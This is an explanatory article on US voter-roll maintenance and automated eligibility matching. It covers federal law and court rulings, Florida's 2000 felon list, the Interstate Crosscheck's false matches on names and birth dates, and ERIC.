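# Automated voter roll checks and mass eligibility challenges in the United States

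## How voter rolls are kept and what federal law allows

A voter roll is a state's official list of registered voters. Every American state except North Dakota requires people to register before they vote in a federal election, and poll workers consult the roll to decide who may cast a ballot. Registered voters die, move away or, in most states, lose the right to vote after a criminal conviction, so election offices have to keep correcting the list, which they call list maintenance. Software does much of this work by comparing the roll with death records, driver's licence files, mail-forwarding requests and immigration records, and flagging registrations that look invalid. Federal agencies and private activists run similar comparisons. Voting-rights groups object that these comparisons flag eligible citizens, while other groups say states leave too many people on the rolls who have died or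 moved away. Both sides sue states.

According to the MIT Election Lab's *Voter list maintenance*, which draws on a 2022 federal survey, 35 states have only local officials add and remove names on the voter roll, while 13 divide the work between local and state officials. A county or town clerk may therefore make the final decision about a name flagged by an automated check run elsewhere.

Voter rolls took their present form under the Help America Vote Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the troubled 2000 presidential election. Before then, local offices in some states kept records in incompatible systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Role in Voter Registration* (2026). The act requires each state to keep a single computerized list with a unique identifier for each voter, and to coordinate that list with its records of deaths and felonies. Motor vehicle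 departments must share data with election officials and with the Social Security Administration. Applicants must supply a driver's licence number or, if they have no licence, the last four digits of a Social Security number, and the state assigns a number to anyone who has neither. Having one file in one format makes bulk comparison practical. But the file need not include full Social Security numbers, which would help greatly in determining whether two entries describe the same person, so much of the matching has to rely on names and dates of birth.

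Rolls go out of date because an election office may not learn when a voter leaves. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Husted v. A. Philip Randolph Institute* (2018), noted that more than 10 percent of Americans moved each year. He cited a 2012 estimate that 24 million registrations, about one in eight, were invalid or significantly inaccurate. He also cited a Postal Service figure that as many as 40 percent of movers do not notify it, but the challengers disputed that figure.

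### From outside data to a removal

Voter roll checks start with outside data, and the Congressional Research Service's *Voter Registration Records and List Maintenance for Federal Elections* (2026) describes many sources. Most states use the National Change of Address file (NCOA), which the Postal Service builds from mail-forwarding requests. Some compare records through the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), a nonprofit whose members are states, and some check citizenship through the federal Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) service. State laws may also let officials act on an obituary or information from a relative. Outside groups submit names too, and in some states private citizens file mass challenges, which are formal objections to the eligibility of many voters at once.

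A program then looks for entries in the outside file that seem to describe someone on the roll. Deciding whether entries in two databases describe the same person is called record linkage. When the program finds such an entry, it flags the registration as possibly invalid. A flag is only a lead, because the program may have matched two different people with the same name, or matched the right person to a misleading record, as when a student forwards mail for a summer.

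An official may next compare the two entries, look for further evidence or write to the voter. After any such review, the office corrects the record, mails a notice and marks the voter inactive, or removes the name from the roll.

Software can also complete this process without human review, as it does for some deaths in Michigan. Circuit Judge Clay (2025) describes the state's procedure in *Public Interest Legal Foundation v. Benson*. Michigan's driver database receives weekly reports of deaths from federal agencies. If the name, date of birth and Social Security number all match exactly, the system updates the voter file automatically. If they match only in part, a state unit reviews the pair by hand and treats three matching data points as enough to confirm a match. That review usually takes seven to ten days, with occasional backlogs of up to four weeks. ERIC also sends Michigan lists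 of possible deaths, which help to catch voters who have no driver's licence or state identity card, and staff check all of these manually.

A false positive is an eligible voter whom an automated check flags, and precision is the share of flagged registrations that really are ineligible. Suppose a roll holds 100,100 names, and 100 of them belong to people who have died. A program flags 90 of the dead, along with one in every 200 of the 100,000 living voters, or 500 people. The program is right about 99.5 percent of living voters, but only 90 of its 590 flags are correct, a precision of about 15 percent. An office that acted on every flag would remove 500 eligible voters along with the 90 dead ones. Precision is low because eligible voters vastly outnumber ineligible ones on any ordinary roll, so even a small error rate among them can produce far more wrong flags than correct ones.

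### What section 8 of the NVRA requires

The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 (NVRA) is the main federal law on removing voters from the rolls. Section 8 (52 U.S.C. § 20507) allows a state to remove a registrant at the registrant's request, for death, for a change of residence and, where state law so provides, for a criminal conviction or mental incapacity. Noncitizenship is not on the list, and members of Congress have introduced bills that would add it to the grounds for general removal programs.

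Federal law requires each state to run "a general program that makes a reasonable effort" to remove people who have died or moved. Any such program must be uniform and nondiscriminatory, must comply with the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and may not remove anyone "by reason of the person's failure to vote."

Section 8 sets a separate procedure for voters who seem to have moved. If a voter confirms in writing that he or she has left the registrar's jurisdiction, the registrar may remove the name. Otherwise the registrar must send a confirmation notice by forwardable mail, with a postage-paid, pre-addressed return card. The notice must warn that the name will come off the roll if the voter neither returns the card nor votes. If no card comes back, the registrar must wait until the day after the second federal general election following the notice to remove the name, and a vote in any election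 in the meantime keeps the voter on the roll. For a notice mailed in June 2025, the wait runs through the elections of November 2026 and November 2028. *Voter rolls, explained*, from the advocacy group Protect Democracy, gives the example of a voter who misses the last election of the waiting period on November 8, 2022, and whose record may be removed the next day. The wait is shorter when the notice goes out just before a general election.

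States often mark such a voter as inactive during the wait. An inactive voter is still registered and can vote, though a poll worker may ask them to confirm their address. If the records wrongly show that a voter has moved, Section 8 allows them to vote at their old polling place after affirming, orally or in writing, that they still live at the same address.

These protections apply only to removals for a change of residence. Section 8 requires no notice or waiting period before a state removes someone as dead or as a convicted felon. A voter wrongly matched to a file of movers therefore has years to correct the error, but one wrongly matched to a death or felony file can lose their registration at once, unless state law or office practice adds a safeguard, such as Michigan's requirement of an exact match before any automatic cancellation.

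Section 8 also requires a state to complete any program "the purpose of which is to systematically remove the names of ineligible ..." at least 90 days before a federal primary or general election. Those 90 days are commonly called the quiet period. The statute exempts removals at the voter's request or for a criminal conviction, mental incapacity or death, as well as corrections to registration records. Change of residence is not exempt, so a state cannot run a bulk removal based on postal data in September of an election year. Officials may still act on individual information during the quiet period, and courts have had to decide what makes a program "systematic."

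Federal law also lets outsiders check how states maintain their voter rolls. States must keep their list-maintenance records for at least two years and let the public inspect them, including the names and addresses of everyone who was sent a confirmation notice and whether each person answered. The Attorney General and private parties may sue over violations. A private party must first write to the state's chief election official and allow 90 days for a correction, or 20 days if the violation occurred within 120 days before a federal election. If it occurred within 30 days before the election, the party may sue without giving notice.

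Six states are exempt from the NVRA. North Dakota has no voter registration, and Idaho, Minnesota, New Hampshire, Wisconsin and Wyoming have let people register at the polls ever since the law passed. Their procedures for maintaining the rolls are often similar to those in other states, but can be much slower. The Election Assistance Commission's *Election Administration and Voting Survey* (2025), a federal survey of election offices after each general election, describes a New Hampshire check of the rolls that is required only once every ten years. Registration at the polls also makes mistaken removals easier to fix. An eligible voter who learns on Election Day that their registration is gone can register again on the spot in those five states and a number of others, but elsewhere it may be too late.

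### *Husted* and the use of non-voting

Section 8 does not specify how strong the evidence of a move must be before a state mails a confirmation notice. That question reached the Supreme Court in a case from Ohio. The state sent notices to people in the postal file, which nobody contested. Under a second procedure, the Supplemental Process, it also sent them to anyone with no "voter activity" for two years, a term that covered voting, signing a petition and updating an address. Recipients who did not respond and stayed inactive for four more years lost their registrations. Two advocacy groups and an Ohio resident sued, arguing that the state was removing people for failing to vote. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision in June 2018 by five votes to four.

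Alito's argument depends on the words "by reason of." If they barred every removal to which non-voting contributed, they would also bar the notice procedure, which requires two missed general elections before removal. Congress cannot have intended that contradiction, he reasoned, so the words must forbid removal for non-voting alone. The Help America Vote Act supports this reading, because it provides that no one may lose a registration "solely by reason of a failure to vote." Ohio also required an unanswered notice, so non-voting was not the sole cause. The challengers argued, alternatively, that a state needs some reliable indicator of a move before it sends a notice. Alito found no such requirement in the statute. States may use whatever trigger they think best, so long as it is uniform, nondiscriminatory and consistent with the Voting Rights Act.

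Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent focused on a different word, "confirm". Under the statute, the notice is used to "confirm" a change of address, and Breyer argued that a state cannot confirm a move it had no reason to believe had happened. He thought a forwarding request or a returned piece of non-forwardable mail gives a state such a reason, but two years without voting does not. He also thought an unanswered card adds almost nothing, because most people who receive one never send it back, whether or not they have moved. Alito replied that Congress had already decided to treat an unanswered card as some evidence of a move when the voter then misses two elections, and that the Court had no authority to second-guess that judgment.

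The two justices disagreed partly about a question of fact, and later figures bear on it. The Election Assistance Commission's *Errata Note* (2026), which corrects the survey of the 2024 election, reports that 68.9 percent of confirmation notices drew no response of any kind. Voters returned about 3.3 million cards, and roughly 2.4 million of those confirmed a valid registration, some with a new address. These figures do not measure the precision of states' checks for people who have moved, since many notices went to people whom nobody suspected of moving. Among states that recorded their reasons, 69 percent of notices were part of routine mailings to all registered voters, and 25.7 percent went to people who might have moved. But when a state writes to everyone and most recipients do not reply, silence alone can hardly show that they have moved. On that narrow point Breyer seems to have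 been right. The figures do not bear on Alito's reading of the statute or test the combination of silence and years of non-voting on which Ohio relied.

Studies of removals provide more direct evidence. In a conference paper comparing the sources that states use to find voters who have moved, Swift and Loving (2026) conclude that not voting is a particularly inaccurate sign of a move. *Measuring Mistakes* examines the 158,857 registrations that Ohio scheduled for removal in June 2024. It uses five months of weekly copies of the state's voter file to count the removed voters who reappear under the same name and address. This is a sensible test, but it misses eligible people who did not register again because they never learned of their removal or did not bother.

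### Notices and removals in the latest survey

The Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026) counts 211,144,275 active registered voters at the November 2024 election. Between the close of registration for the 2022 election and the close for 2024, states sent 38,803,086 confirmation notices and removed 21,298,175 registrations. The notices equalled 19.1 percent of active voters, up from 13.7 percent in the 2022 survey, and the removals equalled 9.1 percent of everyone registered.

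| Reason for removal, 2022–2024 | Share of removals |
|---|---|
| No response to a notice, then two missed federal general elections | 33.5% |
| Moved out of the jurisdiction | 30.8% |
| Death | 21.6% |
| Duplicate registration | 8.1% |
| Other | 3.4% |
| Voter's own request | 2.6% |
| Criminal conviction or incarceration | 1.5% |

The shares do not add up to 100 percent because some states did not report every item. National averages also hide some odd local patterns. In Texas, 50.9 percent of removals were of duplicate records, and Indiana gave no category for 69.5 percent of its removals. The survey has no separate line for noncitizens, so any such removals that states reported would fall under "other". By far the largest part of list maintenance concerns people who have moved or died, however much of the public debate is about citizenship. The survey relies on the states' own reasons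 for the 21 million removals and does not estimate how many were mistakes.

### Suits for more removals and for fewer

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* (2025) describes the opposing pressures on election officials. Some advocacy groups treat removals as disenfranchisement and call them "purging," while others call the rolls "dirty" and want more cancellations. The center holds that well-designed policies can serve both access and integrity. Lawsuits from both sides mostly target states. Voting-rights groups sue over removals they consider wrongful, as the A. Philip Randolph Institute did in Ohio. Judicial Watch and the Public Interest Legal Foundation, both conservative legal groups, sue states for removing too few voters.

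Their case has a clear basis, since rolls do contain people who should not be on them. The Election Assistance Commission calls this inevitable, given how long the NVRA procedure takes. The length of the procedure also means that a raw count of names proves little. The Arizona Secretary of State's *Motion to Dismiss* (2024), filed in a suit over that state's rolls, pointed out that a person who left Arizona in 2019 would generally still appear in some registration statistics because federal law requires it. In Alaska, active registrations in 2024 equaled 104.5 percent of the estimated population of adult citizens. A ratio like that may reflect neglect, compliance with the waiting period, or an imprecise population estimate.

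The Foundation's suit against Michigan avoided this difficulty by identifying specific people. In September 2020 the group told the state that 34,000 dead people were on its active rolls. State officials asked for the list and the matching criteria, and in October the group sent more than 27,000 records, which it said it had found by matching full names, full dates of birth, Social Security numbers and credit address histories against a federal death index. The state did not reply, and its elections director later testified that the 2020 election had left the office no time. The list covered about one in 300 registrations on Michigan's roll and contained possible matches that the state would have had to check before acting on them.

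The Foundation sued in November 2021, and Judicial Watch (2024) filed a brief in its support on appeal. Public Interest Legal Foundation's *Michigan Voter Roll Clean-Up Case Heads to Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals* (2024) presented the appeal as a chance to settle what "reasonable" means. The Sixth Circuit settled the question against the Foundation in May 2025. It noted that Michigan had cancelled between 400,000 and 450,000 registrations of dead voters from 2019 to March 2023. Michigan also ranked between fourth and sixth among the states for such removals in four successive election cycles, although it is only tenth in voting-age population. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* quotes the central holding that a state that actively works to remove dead registrants using state and federal death records is making "an inherently rational, sensible attempt" to keep its lists accurate.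 The Michigan Secretary of State's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) paraphrases the standard as requiring a serious, rational and sensible effort, but not an optimal one.

The test thus applies to the program rather than to the names it missed. The Public Interest Legal Foundation's *Petition for writ of certiorari* (2025), which asked the Supreme Court to take the case, argued that the group had produced "credible and weighty facts" against the reasonableness of Michigan's efforts. The group wanted the suit to continue because those facts were in dispute. The argument has some merit, since a program can look sensible on paper and still work badly. But a stricter test would press states to act on outside lists faster than they could check them, and the Foundation's list, however carefully prepared, had not undergone such a check when the state received it.

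Together, the ruling and *Husted* leave states a great deal of room both to remove registrants and to keep them. Ohio could start the removal process on weak evidence of a move, and Michigan could leave some dead registrants in place, as long as each followed a defensible procedure. Neither court set a minimum precision for the matching. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the Michigan case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Public Interest Legal Foundation v. Benson*. The Sixth Circuit's reading therefore stands in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, and the Supreme Court has yet to define "reasonable effort."

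## Matching by name and date of birth: Florida's felon list and the Interstate Crosscheck

The only identifying details that states consistently include in public voter files are first name, last name and date of birth, and two large programs relied on them. Florida used them before the 2000 presidential election to look for people with felony convictions on its roll. Kansas led the Interstate Crosscheck, which used them from 2005 until 2019 to look for people registered in more than one state. Both programs found many real matches but also flagged large numbers of voters whose records merely resembled someone else's.

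### Florida's list in 2000

In 2000 Florida was one of eight states that permanently barred people with felony convictions from voting unless they won clemency. Officials began searching the roll for them after the 1997 Miami mayoral election, in which felons voted and someone cast ballots in the names of the dead. A 1998 law required the state's Division of Elections to hire a private company for the search, and the division paid Database Technologies, later called DBT Online, about $3.2 million to do it. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Voting Irregularities in Florida During the 2000 Presidential Election* (2001) draws on sworn testimony from the people who ran the program.

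DBT compared the voter roll with criminal, death and clemency records, and with conviction files from ten other states. George Bruder, a DBT vice president, testified that the company had recommended exact matches on first and middle names, but state officials wanted a broader search. They accepted last names that were a 90 percent match, counted nicknames, and ignored the order of first and middle names, so that Deborah Ann matched Ann Deborah. The Los Angeles Times' *Florida Net Too Wide in Purge of Voter Rolls* (2001) gives the last-name threshold as 80 percent. In March 1999 Emmett Mitchell, a lawyer for the division, told DBT that the state preferred a list with more doubtful matches and would let the counties make the final decision. DBT's project manager replied that this might produce false positives.

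The state matched names loosely because clerks misspell them and people with criminal records often use aliases, a spokesman for the Florida Department of State told Kissell (2002) in *Felon Follies*. A loose match followed by a careful check can find people an exact match would miss. But the division gave the 67 county supervisors no common method for checking, and some had neither the staff nor the records to do it.

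DBT's first list for 2000, delivered in April, contained 181,157 names of suspected felons, dead people and duplicate registrants. The company soon found that about 8,000 of the supposed felons had committed only misdemeanors in Texas. The corrected list had 173,127 names, 57,746 of them suspected felons. The division's director believed that no one had been removed from the rolls because of the Texas error, but two members of a state task force said that many of those voters learned on Election Day that they had been removed.

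In 1999 DBT's statistician reported a confidence level of 99.9 percent for the company's method, after a manual check of 6,760 randomly chosen records found five errors. According to the Commission, the test measured how often the method missed ineligible voters. It therefore did not show what share of the people on the list were actually ineligible.

The counties treated the names very differently, as figures and interviews gathered by Kissell show.

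| County | Names or letters | What the supervisor did |
|---|---|---|
| Leon | 694 names | Staff checked each one and removed 34 |
| Miami-Dade | 7,150 letters in 1999 and 2000 | Removed those who did not reply; 1,277 replied, and the office cleared 469 of them |
| Hillsborough | A little over 3,000 names | Removed about 2,300 |
| Broward | 4,800 letters | Stopped using the list after the replies |
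| Palm Beach | Spot checks only | Did not use the list |

None of these figures measures the precision of the whole list. Leon County could confirm only 5 percent of its names as felons, but some of the others may also have had convictions. In Miami-Dade, 37 percent of those who replied had no disqualifying conviction, but people with a clean record had the most reason to reply. The state police heard from about 5,000 voters on the list and found that roughly half had no felony conviction in Florida.

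Broader estimates of the error rate vary as much. Stuart (2002), in *Databases, Felons, and Voting*, concluded that probably more than 25 percent of the names were wrong. An expert for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which sued over the list, was ready to testify that about 74 percent were. In July 2002 the contractor screened 94,282 names again with stricter criteria, including full Social Security numbers, and only 2,563 remained. That result overstates the error because Florida did not routinely collect Social Security numbers from voters, so the screening would have dropped real felons whose numbers were missing.

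Willie D. Whiting, a clergyman in Tallahassee, learned at his polling place that he was no longer on the roll. The county had confused him with Willie J. Whiting, a convicted felon born two days later. He voted only after threatening to call a lawyer.

Nobody knows how many eligible voters lost their registrations before the 2000 election, in which George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. The most conservative figure in *Bill Nelson compares Rick Scott's voter purge with a 2000 attempt* (Sanders, 2012) comes from a 2001 Palm Beach Post investigation, which counted at least 1,100. Of these, 108 were cleared of a felony after the election, and the other 996 had convictions in other states but should have kept their civil rights in Florida. So about nine in ten of the wrongful removals in that count came from misreading clemency law, which better name matching would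 not have prevented. A much higher figure, 12,023, is the number of people who dropped off the felon list when the state applied the standards of its settlement with the NAACP. It includes people in counties that never acted on the list.

The list also affected Black voters most. They made up at least 62 percent of the people Miami-Dade removed for not replying, in a county that was 20 percent Black. Stuart found more Black voters than white or Latino voters on the list by mistake. Black Floridians were more likely to have convictions, and loosely matching voters against a file in which one group is over-represented will probably flag more innocent members of that group too. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights concluded that the program had deprived "countless" eligible voters of their vote. Commissioners Thernstrom and Redenbaugh (2001) rejected the whole report and called its statistical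 analysis "deeply flawed" in *The Florida Election Report*. The Los Angeles Times reviewed thousands of pages of records and found no evidence that anyone had illegally conspired to keep Black people from voting.

### The withdrawn list of 2004

Florida tried again in May 2004 under rules that the parties and the court had approved in the NAACP settlement. The new rules required a voter and a felon to share a first name, last name and date of birth, and they excluded any pair whose recorded race differed. The race condition should have reduced false positives, but Fessenden (2004) reported in *Florida List for Purge of Voters Proves Flawed* that it removed almost every Hispanic felon from the list. Florida voters could register as Hispanic, but the felon database allowed only white, Black, Asian, Indian and unknown. A voter registered as Hispanic therefore did not match his own criminal record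 unless the police had listed his race as unknown.

The list had nearly 48,000 people on it, of whom 61 were Hispanic and more than 22,000 were Black. Hispanics made up about 8 percent of the state's voters, and Black people about 11 percent. The list included 28,025 Democrats and 9,521 Republicans. State officials said the omission of Hispanics was unintentional. According to a 2004 press report reposted by the election-reform group VotersUnite, DBT had warned the state in 1998 that such a list could leave out Hispanics.

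The state withdrew the list on July 10, nine days after releasing it. According to Fox News' *Florida officials won't use felon list* (2004), the list also included about 2,700 people who had received clemency. Counting the flagged voters by race would have revealed the missing Hispanic names within minutes, without checking any criminal records.

### How Crosscheck worked

After the Help America Vote Act of 2002 gave every state a central computerized list, states could compare their rolls with one another. In 2005 Kansas, Iowa, Missouri and Nebraska agreed to compare theirs, and the program, the Interstate Crosscheck, grew to nearly 30 states. Kris Kobach, the Kansas secretary of state from 2011 to 2019, promoted it heavily. He told the Justice Department that it was "one of the most important systems" his state had for checking its roll, according to KCUR (2017), a Kansas City public radio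 station.

Each member state uploaded its voter file, with names, birth dates, voter numbers, counties and registration dates. MIT Election Lab's *Interstate voter registration data matching* (2025) describes the early procedure as database queries for exact matches on first name, middle name, last name and date of birth. By 2012 the program no longer required middle names to match. Each state got back a list of its own registrations that shared a first name, last name and birth date with a registration in another member state. The list also showed middle names, addresses and, where both states held them, the last four digits of each person's Social Security number, so that officials could judge the pairs themselves.

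In 2012 Interstate Crosscheck compared more than 45 million registrations and flagged over a million. The following year it publicized 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters" in 15 states. Most of those registrations did not involve a second vote, and some of the pairs belonged to two different people.

### Why strangers match

Suppose that 500 people called Maria Garcia are on the roll in one state and 400 in another, and that every one of them is a different person. Each woman in the first state can pair with each in the second, which makes 500 × 400 = 200,000 pairs. If their birth dates spread evenly over 50 years, or about 18,262 days, the chance that any one pair shares a date is 1 in 18,262. The expected number of matches is

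200,000 ÷ 18,262 ≈ 11.

The program would flag about 11 pairs even if nobody had registered twice. If nine women with that name had each moved from one state to the other and left an old registration behind, the list would have about 20 pairs, and fewer than half would be correct.

The same rule works very well for rare names. If five people in the first state and four in the second share a name, there are only 20 possible pairs, and the expected number of chance matches is about 0.001. A match is strong evidence of a single person when the name is rare but weak evidence when it is common, so officials who know only the overall precision will trust matches on common names too much.

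If the last four digits of the Social Security number must also match, the expected number of chance matches falls from 11 to about 0.0011, because two strangers share those digits about once in 10,000 cases. That is roughly one chance match for every 900 names as common as this one. All nine real pairs still match unless a clerk has mistyped a digit.

First names go in and out of fashion, so the birth dates of people who share a name cluster, which makes chance matches more common. If all 900 women had been born within the same 20 years, the expected number of chance matches would rise from 11 to 27.

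McDonald and Levitt (2008) applied this reasoning to voter fraud in *Seeing Double Voting: An Extension of the Birthday Problem*. The birthday problem shows that in a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. In New Jersey's 2004 election, they found 884 pairs of votes with the same first name, last name and date of birth. They then simulated how many pairs would arise by chance, drawing birth years from the ages of actual voters and treating every day of the year as equally likely. They estimated that 300 to 500 people had voted twice and that the remaining pairs, 43 to 66 percent of the total, were coincidences.

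### How many people voted twice in 2012

Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *One Person, One Vote*, refined the method and applied it to the whole country. They began with a commercial voter file of about 126 million votes from the 2012 presidential election. An implausible 14 percent of the votes belonged to people listed as born on the first of a month, a date that some election offices enter when they do not know the real one. The researchers excluded those votes and seven states whose records looked unreliable, leaving about 104 million votes.

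They then worked name by name and birth year by birth year. Take all *n* votes cast by people with one name and one birth year. These make *N* = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Let *c* be the chance that two different people in the group share a birthday, and *k* the number of people who voted twice. All *k* of the real double votes match, and so does a fraction *c* of the remaining pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs is

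*m* = *k* + *c*(*N* − *k*).

Solving for the unknown gives

*k* = (*m* − *cN*) ÷ (1 − *c*).

With 200 voters in a group, *N* is 19,900. If every birthday is equally likely, *c* is 1/365 and chance should produce about 54.5 matching pairs. If the file contains 57, the estimate is about 2.5 double voters. One group provides almost no information, since 57 matches could easily be chance, but the sum of the estimates over every name and year is useful.

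Much of the work went into estimating *c*. More babies are born on weekdays than on weekends and more in autumn than in other seasons, and some names are more common among people born on certain dates. Women called June tend to have June birthdays, and many women called Josefina were born on March 19, the feast associated with the name. Allowing for these patterns cut the estimate of double votes by about a quarter. McDonald and Levitt's method, applied to the same data, gives about 200,000 double votes, almost ten times as many, mainly because it does not account for yearly changes in the popularity of names.

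The file contained 763,133 pairs of votes with the same name and birth date. Goel and colleagues estimated that 21,724 of these pairs were double votes and that the other 97 percent were votes by two different people. Scaled up to all 129 million votes cast, the estimate was 33,346 double votes, or about one for every 4,000 voters.

Even that estimate is probably too high, because election offices sometimes credit a vote to the wrong registration. Charles Jeter, a North Carolina legislator, appeared to have voted in two states in 2004 because his mother had signed the South Carolina poll book next to his old entry. Wrongly crediting votes to 1.3 percent of unused registrations would explain nearly all the apparent double votes. The researchers checked for such errors by comparing Philadelphia's paper poll books for 2010 with its electronic records in 47 precincts. About 1 percent of registrations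 with no vote on paper had one in the electronic file. If Philadelphia were typical, the national estimate would fall to about 10,000 double votes, or one in 13,000 votes. Nobody has measured the national error rate, though, and Philadelphia may not be typical.

### What the Iowa data show about Crosscheck

Goel and colleagues asked every member state for the lists it had received from Crosscheck. Only Iowa supplied them in a form that showed whether the Social Security digits of each pair agreed. In 65 percent of the 100,140 pairs on Iowa's 2012 list, at least one state lacked the digits, so an official had no quick way to tell whether the two records belonged to the same person. The remaining 34,900 pairs divide as follows.

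| Votes in 2012 | Same last four digits | Different last four digits |
|---|---|---|
| Under both registrations | 7 | 1,476 |
| Under the older one only | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Under the newer or undated one only | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Under neither | 14,008 | 3,178 |
| All pairs | 25,987 | 8,913 |

About 74 percent of these pairs were one person with two registrations. The share was 70 percent in the 2014 list. Most of the duplicate registrations Crosscheck flagged were therefore real, at least where the digits were available.

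Crosscheck was almost always wrong when it flagged double voting. Of the 1,483 pairs in which both registrations had a vote, only seven were the same person, so 99.5 percent were false matches. News reports have often confused this result with the one for duplicate registrations. In *Kansas among nine states to swap voter rolls with Texas*, for example, Kaminski (2025) wrote that the program "produced false positives 99% of the time," which is correct for apparent double votes but far too high for duplicate registrations.

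Even when two registrations belong to the same person, a state can cancel the wrong one. Crosscheck's guide for member states recommended cancelling the older registration when the Social Security digits agreed and the middle names were consistent. But in 2,542 of the Iowa pairs with matching digits, the voter had used only the older registration. Cancelling the older registrations would have blocked 2,542 apparently legitimate votes to prevent seven double votes, a ratio of about 363 to 1, which Goel and colleagues round to "more than 300." The ratio for 2014 was about 224 to 1.

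The registration with the older date is often the current one because some states record the day a person first registered and others the day of the latest change. If someone registers in Iowa in 2012, moves to another state and votes there in 2014, and returns in 2016, Iowa may reactivate the old registration with its 2012 date, so the current registration looks like the one to cancel.

The ratio is based on a small number of double votes, and on pairs from a single state that included the digits. Goel and colleagues point out that even if double voting were five to ten times as common, the rule would still block far more votes than it prevented. Some of the voters counted as impeded could also have registered again in time to vote. However, the published ratio counts only pairs with matching digits. An office that checked only names and birth dates would also have cancelled the older registration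 in pairs that were two different people, and 3,154 of those registrations had been used to vote. Adding them brings the ratio to about 800 to 1.

Kentucky had run into a similar problem in 2006, when it tested matching voter records with South Carolina and Tennessee. All three states held full Social Security numbers, which should show whether two records belong to the same person. Kentucky removed 8,105 voters who appeared to have registered more recently in one of the other states, but a month later 259 of them came to vote in its primary. MIT Election Lab calls this a 10 percent error rate, although 259 is only about 3 percent of those removed. Neither figure counts wrongly removed voters who stayed home, as most voters do in a primary. A court ordered Kentucky to restore everyone it had removed.

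Oregon and Washington used a slower process in 2008. They compared 5.5 million records and found 8,292 possible duplicates, then wrote to 1,312 voters in counties along their shared border to ask which registration they wanted to cancel. The two states removed 731 registrations based on the replies and made no changes for voters who did not respond.

### The Indiana rulings

Indiana went furthest in acting on Crosscheck matches alone. A 2017 law, Act 442, required county officials to cancel an Indiana registration, without having to contact the voter first, if someone with the same name and birth date had registered later in another member state. Common Cause Indiana, the League of Women Voters of Indiana and the state branch of the NAACP sued. A federal district court blocked the law in June 2018, and a federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, upheld the injunction in *Common Cause Indiana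 v. Lawson* in August 2019.

Registering in another state suggests that a voter has moved, but section 8 of the NVRA allows a state to cancel a registration for that reason only with the voter's written confirmation or after notice and a waiting period. Act 442 conflicted with section 8 because it cancelled the old registration without either. According to Ballot Access News' *Seventh Circuit Supports U.S. District Court Injunction Against Indiana Voter Registration Restriction* (2019), the court also distinguished voting in two states on the same day, which is illegal, from being registered in both.

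In 2020, Indiana replaced the law with Act 334, which ended the state's part in Crosscheck and set up the Indiana Data Enhancement Association. Justia's *Common Cause Indiana v. Sullivan* (2021) describes the association as "functionally identical" to Crosscheck. County officials now had to judge, for each match, whether the two records described the same person, whether the other registration was the later one, and whether the voter had authorized the cancellation when registering in the other state. The district court ruled against the new law in August 2020. The Seventh Circuit affirmed in July 2021, in a decision also known as *League of Women Voters of Indiana v. Sullivan*.

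Act 334 would have improved accuracy, since human review would probably have caught some mistakes. The court rejected it because the NVRA requires the voter personally to authorize a cancellation, and an official's conclusion about the voter does not meet that requirement. The objection would have applied even if every match had been correct.

The Indiana decisions are compatible with *Husted*, which let Ohio mail notices on weak evidence of a move. A state may apparently mail a notice because of a match with another state's roll, but it may not treat the match as a substitute for the notice. The decisions limit the harm from a false match but set no standard for the matching itself. A state that mails notices to people who merely share a name with a voter elsewhere still relies on them to open their mail.

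### The end of Crosscheck and what replaced it

Crosscheck stopped operating because of its poor security. In 2017 public records requests showed that the program kept its files on an insecure server and that officials sent usernames and passwords by email. The names, birth dates and partial Social Security numbers of 945 voters became public. The American Civil Liberties Union of Kansas sued in 2018 over voters' privacy. Scott Schwab, who succeeded Kobach, settled the case in 2019 by agreeing not to use the program, and it has been dormant since.

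Many states now compare their rolls through ERIC, which also uses driver's licence data. It had 24 member states and the District of Columbia in May 2025. Other states, including several that have left ERIC, exchange files directly. Alabama started its own database in 2023, and nine states have signed agreements to share data with it. In September 2025 Texas announced agreements with nine states, including Kansas, and two months later Kansas made a similar agreement with Missouri. A spokeswoman for Schwab described "a national surge in one-to-one state agreements," according to KCUR's *Missouri and Kansas officials agree to share voter registration details* (2025).

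The agreement covers 1.87 million registrations in Kansas and 4.13 million in Missouri. Neither state has estimated how many people are on both rolls. Loud Light, a Kansas voting-rights group, asked how the arrangement differs from Crosscheck, which the public descriptions of these agreements do not explain. The states promise encryption and confidentiality, which Crosscheck lacked, but give few details of how they match records. Working with one state at a time does not reduce coincidental matches between any two rolls. Whether the new comparisons are more accurate depends on whether both states exchange Social Security digits or licence numbers, and on how many of their records include them.

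Evidence that a voter has moved can also come from the voter's own dealings with another state. The Kansas Secretary of State, in answers to a U.S. House committee, described legislation proposed in 2026 that would let the office use reports of Kansas driver's licences cancelled because another state had issued a new one. The driver applied for the new licence in person or in writing, so such a report is much better evidence than a shared name and birthday, though a licence agency can still attach it to the wrong voter.

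## Finding voters who have moved: ERIC and the Wisconsin poll books

ERIC differs from Crosscheck mainly in its use of driver's licence records. Seven states, four with Republican election chiefs and three with Democratic ones, founded ERIC in 2012 with help from the Pew Charitable Trusts, a research and policy nonprofit. Its members govern and fund it. A new member pays a one-time fee of $25,000, and annual dues for 2023–24 ranged from about $37,000 to $174,000, according to ERIC's *FAQ's*.

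### What ERIC compares

ERIC's *Bylaws* (2025) require every member to send its voter roll, including inactive registrations, and its file of driver's licences and identity cards at least once every 60 days. Both files include names, addresses, birth dates and the last four digits of Social Security numbers. States must leave out anyone whose record shows they are not a citizen. ERIC then adds the Social Security Administration's death records and the NCOA file.

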